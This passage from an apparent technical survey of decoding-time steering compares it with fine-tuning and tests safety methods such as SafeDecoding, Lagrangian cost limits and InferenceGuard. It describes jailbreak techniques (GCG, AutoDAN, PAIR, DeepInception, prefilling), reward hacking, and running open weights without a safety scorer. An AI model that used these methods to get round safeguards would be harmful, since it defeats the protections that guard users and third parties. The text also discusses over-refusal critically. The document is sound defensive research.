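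These margins probably overstate the case against fine-tuning. A win rate of 52% is hardly better than no training, which suggests a weak baseline, and Quamar and colleagues trained only small sets of added weights. In the main experiments, AdaSearch also had the same computing budget as generating 30 answers and choosing the best, while a fine-tuned model generates one. A test on a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained with DPO is more informative. On prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, AdaSearch's answers beat that model's ordinary ones 73% of the time, so selection still improved the model's answers after training.

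AdaSearch selects blocks rather than reweighting tokens. In the grammar-practice test described earlier, a more recent test of reweighting itself, FUDGE did better than a fine-tuned model. The steered models in all these comparisons had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

### Training cost and cost per token

Fine-tuning costs a lot once, whereas steering costs a little on every token. A rough calculation shows where they meet. Deng and Raffel count a forward pass as about two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass as twice that. Training on one token therefore costs as much as generating three. If the training set has D tokens and steering adds a fraction h to the cost of each generated token, the two methods have cost the same after

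3D / h generated tokens

The fine-tuned baseline in the 2021 detoxification test was trained on 63 million tokens of web text. DExperts with large experts triples the computation of generating with GPT-2 Large (h = 2), so its extra computation equals that of one training pass over this text after about 95 million generated tokens. At 500 tokens per answer, that is 190,000 answers, which a busy service could produce in a day. RAD adds only 3% to the computation of LLaMA 65B (h = 0.03), so its extra computation equals that of one training pass after 6.3 billion tokens, or 12.6 million answers.

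The calculation leaves out the compute needed to train the scorer, which is small if the scorer is small. It also assumes that fine-tuning takes one pass over existing text. Reinforcement learning has to generate and score new text throughout training, which moves the break-even point further away. Steering also takes more memory, because the server must hold the scorer alongside the base model. None of this changes the main conclusion that steering takes a lot of extra compute for small models with heavy traffic and little when the base model is many times larger than the scorer.

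### Adjusting and reusing the controls

A fine-tuned model has one built-in balance between its goals, and changing that balance normally requires retraining. With weighted decoding, the operator can adjust the balance for each request by changing λ. Mitchell and colleagues demonstrated this with two small Llama 2 models, one fine-tuned to be helpful and the other to be harmless. By mixing the two log-ratios in different proportions, they moved smoothly from one goal to the other. Replacing the small untuned model with the 70-billion-parameter one improved the trade-off further, also without further training.

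Proxy-tuning also lets developers adjust the steering strength, λ, at decoding time. When Liu and colleagues raised λ from 0.2 to 2 on misleading questions, the share of true answers kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4, perhaps because stronger steering made the model decline to answer more often. A developer who had fine-tuned the large model instead would have had to choose a balance between the two in advance.

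A developer who replaces the base model must repeat the fine-tuning, whereas a weighted-decoding scorer may still work with the new model, as CD-Q's did within the PaLM 2 family. This advantage is limited, because a new vocabulary makes some scorers less effective and others unusable, and λ needs retesting even if the vocabulary stays the same.

### Lost abilities and missing skills

Training a model on a narrow goal can make it forget other things, which researchers sometimes call the alignment tax. Weighted decoding keeps the original model available at λ = 0. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that reweighting also preserves more knowledge. On misleading questions, the proxy-tuned 70-billion-parameter model gave true answers 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the chat model, and was informative almost as often. But the chat model was much better at arithmetic, so the result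 does not show a general advantage.

Steering can also damage a model's other abilities while it is switched on. In the experiments with learned control strengths described earlier, a reward model trained on mathematics made Llama and Qwen worse at following general instructions. The GPT-2 detoxification tests do not show which approach does less harm, because they measured toxicity, perplexity and diversity but not performance on other tasks.

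A scorer can promote only the qualities it can detect. A toxicity classifier can't detect correct code, so no value of λ will give the base model the ability to program. If the scorer is a language model that has a skill, reweighting can transfer some of that skill. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on arithmetic solutions that put the final answer after four hash marks, then used it to steer larger models. The larger models had never been trained on this format but followed it in more than 99.7% of answers. Steering was less effective at transferring the arithmetic. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 53.9% of the problems with steering, compared with 67.9% after direct training. A solution requires many correct choices, which the small model often gets wrong, while the format depends on only a few predictable tokens.

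### Which method to try first

The table lists which method to try first in common situations, based on these results. Readers can then test that choice on their real task with the evaluation steps in the previous section.

| Situation | Start with | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider returns only finished text | Prompting, or choosing the best of several answers | Reweighting needs token probabilities, and fine-tuning needs the weights or a training service |
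| The logits are available but training the model is impossible or too expensive | Weighted decoding, or proxy-tuning if a suitable small pair exists | Neither changes the large model |
| A small model serves heavy traffic with one fixed requirement | Fine-tuning | Steering can double or triple the cost of every token |
| The base model is at least ten times larger than the scorer | Weighted decoding with a scorer that runs once or twice per token | The extra computation is usually 20% or less |
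| Users need different settings, or the requirements change often | Weighted decoding | The operator can change λ for each request |
| Only a few hundred examples of unwanted text exist | DExperts | About 650 toxic comments were enough to match GeDi |
| The wanted text is very unlikely under the base model | Fine-tuning | RAD lost much more fluency than Quark when turning positive prompts negative |
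| The model needs a new skill, such as programming | Fine-tuning | Proxy-tuning closed only about a third of the gap on code at 70 billion parameters |
| Other people will run the model from its weights | Fine-tuning | A decoding rule is not part of the weights, so users can leave it out |
| A good reward model exists and several drafts per answer are affordable | Blockwise selection or best-of-K | Both gave better results than token-by-token steering on helpfulness and harmlessness |
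| A fine-tuned model is good but not good enough | Steering on top of fine-tuning | DPO cut the number of candidates CD-Q needed from 32 to 8 |

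## Making a chat assistant safer at decoding time

In the detoxification experiments described earlier, a single insult could make a short continuation toxic. With a chat assistant, the larger worry is that it will help someone do harm. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tests a prompt that tells the model to play a business owner planning insurance fraud. A workable plan could be polite throughout, so a toxicity classifier would not flag it, while a refusal might mention both fraud and arson. The scorer therefore has to judge what the whole answer would enable, which is harder to predict from a few tokens than rudeness is.

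An assistant can also fail by refusing too often. A model that refuses every request is useless, even though no attack on it succeeds. Safety studies therefore need to measure more than the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with. They also need either a general helpfulness score or the share of harmless questions that the model refuses.

### Steering only the first two tokens

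A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Xu and colleagues noticed that a successful jailbreak does not remove refusals from the model's predictions. When they attacked Vicuna, an open chat model with seven billion parameters, "Sure" was by far the most probable first token. But "Sorry", "I" and "As", which can begin a refusal, were still among the top candidates. Their method, SafeDecoding, promotes such tokens with the help of a safety-tuned copy of the model:

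1. Give the model 36 harmful requests and generate two answers to each. Keep the answers that GPT-4 recognises as refusals, and fine-tune a copy of the model on them. This takes less than a minute.
2. For each of the first two tokens of a reply, rank the vocabulary by probability under both models. Go down the two lists together until they have at least five tokens in common, and use those as the candidates.
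3. Give each candidate the weight P + λ(P⁺ − P), where P is its probability under the original model and P⁺ its probability under the copy. Xu and colleagues set λ to 3 and pick the token with the highest weight.
4. From the third token on, let the original model write alone.

The copy is trained on the model's own refusals because public safety data would change the opening words of the copy's responses too much. The two models' lists of likely next tokens would then have few sensible tokens in common.

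SafeDecoding adds probabilities, so it is not weighted decoding in the strict sense. The multiplying version would be P · (P⁺/P)^λ, which is the DExperts formula with the original model as the anti-expert. Both versions give the original model at λ = 0 and the copy at λ = 1, but they differ beyond that. Here are some invented probabilities for the first token of a reply to a jailbreak, with the weights before rescaling at λ = 3:

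| Token | Original model | Safety-tuned copy | Weight by adding | Weight by multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.85 | 0.05 | −1.55 | 0.0002 |
| I | 0.06 | 0.70 | 1.98 | 95 |
| a stray token | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 100 |

Both formulas eliminate "Sure". A negative weight is not a probability, but this doesn't matter if the decoder always picks the highest weight. With multiplication, the decoder would choose the stray token, because the copy makes it 100 times as likely as the original model does. Addition depends on the difference between the two probabilities, which is small when both are small.

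Steering two tokens can be enough because the opening of an answer often determines the rest. Xu and colleagues build on earlier research into attacks, which found that a model forced to start by agreeing usually goes on to comply. Quamar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they selected blocks of text for harmlessness. With the same total number of samples, drawing most of them for the first blocks worked better than spreading them evenly, and drawing most of them for the last blocks worked worst.

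The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed on Vicuna. GCG appends a string of characters found with the model's gradients, AutoDAN evolves its prompts with a genetic algorithm, PAIR has another language model rewrite the prompt, and DeepInception uses a fixed template. MT-Bench scores how well a model follows ordinary instructions, from 1 to 10.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
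|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 88 | 88 | 100 | 6.70 |
| Safety-tuned copy alone | 8 | 8 | 18 | 0 | 3.46 |
| SafeDecoding | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6.63 |

On its own, the copy resisted most attacks but also refused many harmless requests, which halved its MT-Bench score. SafeDecoding was safer and lost almost none of Vicuna's helpfulness. The candidate rule probably explains part of this. For a harmless request, few refusals appear near the top of the original model's list, so the copy has few to promote. The original model also takes over after two tokens, and an opening such as "I" can still lead to a helpful answer. Because the copy runs so briefly, SafeDecoding added only 7% to the time per token on Vicuna and 3% on Llama 2.

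The attack success rates probably overstate how well SafeDecoding works. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as defeated if the reply contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot", and SafeDecoding steers the model towards such phrases. They report that in 31 of 250 responses, the model first refused and then helped anyway. A search for refusal phrases would count these replies as safe. GPT-4 also rated the harm of each reply from 1 (none) to 5, and these ratings sometimes show a smaller improvement. On Guanaco, another open model, SafeDecoding reduced DeepInception's success rate from 100% to 2%, but the average harm score only from 4.34 to 2.54.

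The method also depends on the model already having some tendency to refuse for SafeDecoding to strengthen. On Dolphin, a version of Llama 2 that its developer intended to be uncensored, SafeDecoding lowered compliance with plainly worded harmful requests only from 90% to 66%, and the DeepInception attack still succeeded every time. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may develop new prompts to get around their defence.

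One known way around such safeguards is a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the answer and the model continues from there. Steering the first two tokens the model adds may come too late, since the prefilled text already contains an agreement to help. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses this attack to test methods that apply a reward throughout the answer, with Llama 3.1 8B as the base model.

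| Method | Attack success | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 54.0% | 6.0% |
| ARGS, reweighting every token | 43.1% | 4.0% |
| Best of 64 complete answers | 34.3% | 0.4% |

Both methods reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals. A safer assistant doesn't have to refuse more often if the scorer can distinguish harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful. But even the best of 64 answers was harmful about a third of the time, and token-by-token steering helped less.

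### Setting the balance with a constraint

A developer who has separate models for helpfulness and harm must decide how much each should count. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) replaces a hand-set weight with a limit on average harm. If r(x) is the reward for helpfulness and c(x) the cost, meaning the harm that a second model sees in the answer, the target becomes

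P(x) · exp(λ · [r(x) − μ · c(x)]), rescaled to sum to one

μ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of harm. (The paper calls it λ, but λ is the control strength here.) Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car, and the base model can give three answers. The first explains how to defeat the lock, the second explains how to get a locksmith or roadside service, and the third refuses. Their base probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 3, 2 and 0, and their costs, which measure harm, are 2, 0 and 0. At λ = 1, μ has the following effect.

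| Price μ | Defeat the lock | Call for help | Refuse | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 2.25 |
| 1.81 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 1.84 |

If the developer allows an average cost of 0.2, the right weight on the cost is 1.81. A lower weight pushes the average cost above 0.2, and a higher one sacrifices helpfulness for more safety than the developer asked for.

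Refusals are rare in this example because the cost model scores the second answer correctly. If it wrongly gave that answer a cost of 1, the refusal rate at μ = 4 would jump from 8% to 82%. When μ is high, small errors in the cost model therefore lead to over-refusal.

The formula follows from the KL-penalised objective described earlier. The developer wants the distribution Q that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty, subject to an average cost of at most τ. The method of Lagrange multipliers moves this limit into the objective by subtracting μ · (average cost − τ). This replaces r with r − μc, and the earlier proof then gives the target distribution. As μ rises, the average cost falls at a rate of λ times the variance of the cost, averaged over prompts. Because a variance is never negative, raising μ never raises the average cost, so a program can find the right μ by repeatedly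 halving the range in which it must lie.

In the experiments, this calibration used 2,000 prompts, with 20 answers to each from the base model. The program scored the answers once, then recalculated only their weights for each penalty it tried. To allow for unrepresentative prompts, the researchers repeated the search on 10,000 resampled sets and chose a penalty near the top of the resulting range. All 10,000 searches took about two minutes in total.

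These are the values of μ for several cost limits when Llama 3.2 3B generates 20 answers and keeps the one with the highest r − μc. A lower cost c means a safer answer, and the zero point of the cost scale is arbitrary.

| Limit on average cost | Price μ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
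| −5.00 | no price is enough | |

Tightening the limit slightly, from −4.25 to −4.50, raises the weight on safety tenfold. Helpfulness then has little effect on the output, and a developer who sees such a jump should look for a safer base model.

The multiplier μ corresponds exactly to a limit on average cost only when whole answers are sampled from the target. A token-by-token decoder can use r − μc as its reward, but it doesn't reproduce the whole-text target, so its average cost may miss the limit. The paper calls μ a heuristic in this case. In its experiments, which used reward and cost models as judges, choosing the best of 20 whole answers balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other method that leaves the weights unchanged. The token-by-token methods ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q made Llama's answers less harmful but also less helpful than its unsteered answers. Safe-RLHF, which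 fine-tunes the model under the same kind of limit, did best overall.

GPT-4o-mini also ranked Safe-RLHF first, but its ratings of the best-of-20 answers hardly changed with the weight on the cost score. The researchers explain that its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings largely move together (a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges), so it may miss a trade-off between them. Some of the improvement may also come from text that reward and cost models score favorably but other readers would not find safer.

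### What a safety guarantee assumes

A limit on average cost can still allow an occasional very harmful answer. If 99 answers have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 20, the average is 0.2, which would satisfy the limit in the locked-car example. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) limits the cost of every answer instead, and claims that this approach keeps answers safe "almost surely", meaning with a probability approaching one.

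The InferenceGuard system starts each answer with a safety budget, set to 10 in the experiments. It subtracts the cost of each new part of the answer and gives a very large penalty to any answer that uses up the budget. InferenceGuard selects blocks of text, as the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding does, rather than reweighting tokens. When the cost model can score only complete answers, a small network predicts from the base model's internal values whether the budget will last.

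In the theory, the penalty for overspending is infinite. The main theorem states that if the best way of choosing tokens has a finite expected penalty, it stays within the budget with probability one. The proof idea is simple, because even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on its assumptions:

- The cost of each part is never negative, so an answer cannot earn back what it has spent.
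- The base model has some way of answering within the budget.
- The decoder finds the best way of choosing tokens. The real program tries a limited number of blocks, relies on imperfect predictions and uses a finite penalty.
- The cost model recognises harm. If it gives a dangerous answer a low cost, the answer satisfies the guarantee.

In practice, InferenceGuard can fall short of the safety its theorem guarantees. It kept 91.04% of answers within the budget on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and 100% on Beaver-7B-v3, which already had such training. These percentages come from a cost model, so 100% does not mean that a person would find every answer harmless. Ji and colleagues also leave jailbreaks to future work.

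Ji and colleagues' comparison with ARGS shows why a running budget works poorly for token-by-token steering. The budget does not affect which tokens the decoder chooses until it runs out, and by then the decoder cannot change the earlier ones. When Ji and colleagues instead subtracted a weighted cost from ARGS's reward, its answers were safe but mostly very short and unhelpful. The total cost can only rise as an answer grows, so the easiest way to keep it low is to stop early.

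### Where the protection can fail

Strong steering favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose the base model writes a certain bad answer once in 100,000 times, and the reward model scores it five points too high but correctly gives all other answers the same reward. The bad answer then has a probability of 0.15% under the target distribution at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 3. Choosing among complete answers has a similar weakness, because a larger pool is more likely to include one that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

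Fine-tuning with the same reward also has this problem, but with weighted decoding an operator can at least lower λ as soon as the problem appears. Candidate filters also help. Berdoz and colleagues report that maximising their token reward without one typically produced degenerate text. A filter removes strange tokens, but it doesn't remove fluent answers that the reward model misjudges. Finding those requires an independent judge, and preferably some human readers.

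A second weakness is that anyone who has the model's weights can run them without the scorer. Safety fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, but further training can remove its effect, sometimes by accident, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2024. That training requires some data and computation, while leaving out a scorer requires neither. Users of a hosted service can't leave out the scorer, and they can train the model further only if the company allows it, so the difference matters mostly for open-weight models. The same arithmetic can also steer a model towards harmful answers, mainly a concern when outsiders have the weights or the full logits.

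Current assistants also do more than write short replies. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens before its answer, so a method like SafeDecoding would have to find where the answer starts, and could still miss a harmful plan in the reasoning. An agent that uses tools might read a customer list, write a message and send it to every address. Each command looks ordinary by itself, and whether the sequence is harmful depends on who asked for it and why.

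In principle, a scorer could estimate the harm of the whole task, since the control likelihood already refers to the finished text. A running budget could track the total of small risks over many steps. But the scorer would need training examples of long tasks and information about what each command did. The safety experiments in this section tested written replies to prompts, so they provide no evidence that steering works for agents.

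### Stopping an answer instead of steering it

A blocking classifier checks the request, the answer or both, and replaces the answer with a standard refusal if it finds harm. It needs no access to the logits, and a company can update it without changing the assistant. It can also judge a complete answer, which is easier than scoring a prefix. But it can only allow or block an answer, whereas steering can lead the model to a different one, such as advice to call a locksmith. A classifier that checks the answer must also either hold it back until it is complete or risk interrupting it while the user is reading.

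Xu and colleagues compared SafeDecoding with three simple blocking methods on Vicuna. The perplexity filter rejects prompts that look like gibberish. In the self-check, Vicuna classifies its own answer as harmful or harmless. The third method uses the safety-tuned copy to screen for jailbreaks. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Defence | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
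| Perplexity filter | 0 | 88 | 88 | 100 |
| Self-check | 12 | 4 | 12 | 88 |
| Safety-tuned copy as classifier | 30 | 70 | 8 | 98 |
| SafeDecoding | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The perplexity filter stopped GCG, which uses odd strings, but had no effect on attacks written in ordinary language. The self-check did better but missed most DeepInception answers. On Llama 2 it also flagged so many harmless answers that the MT-Bench score fell from 6.38 to 1.31, compared with 6.07 under SafeDecoding. These results are weak evidence about blocking in general, because the classifiers were seven-billion-parameter chat models following a short instruction. A larger model trained specifically to recognise harmful answers could do much better.

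Companies have used blocking in chat products since at least 2023, when a study cited by Xu and colleagues found that Bing Chat and Google's Bard filtered content by matching keywords and analysing meaning. The experiments in this section, including those by Xu and colleagues, all used open-weight models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so they do not show whether any company reweights tokens for safety in a product.

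A developer can also combine steering with a classifier. If steering cuts harmful answers from 10% to 2% and the classifier then catches 90% of those that remain, 0.2% get through. This assumes the classifier catches harmful answers as easily after steering as before. If the scorer and the classifier were trained on similar data, the harmful answers that the scorer misses are probably also the hardest for the classifier to detect.
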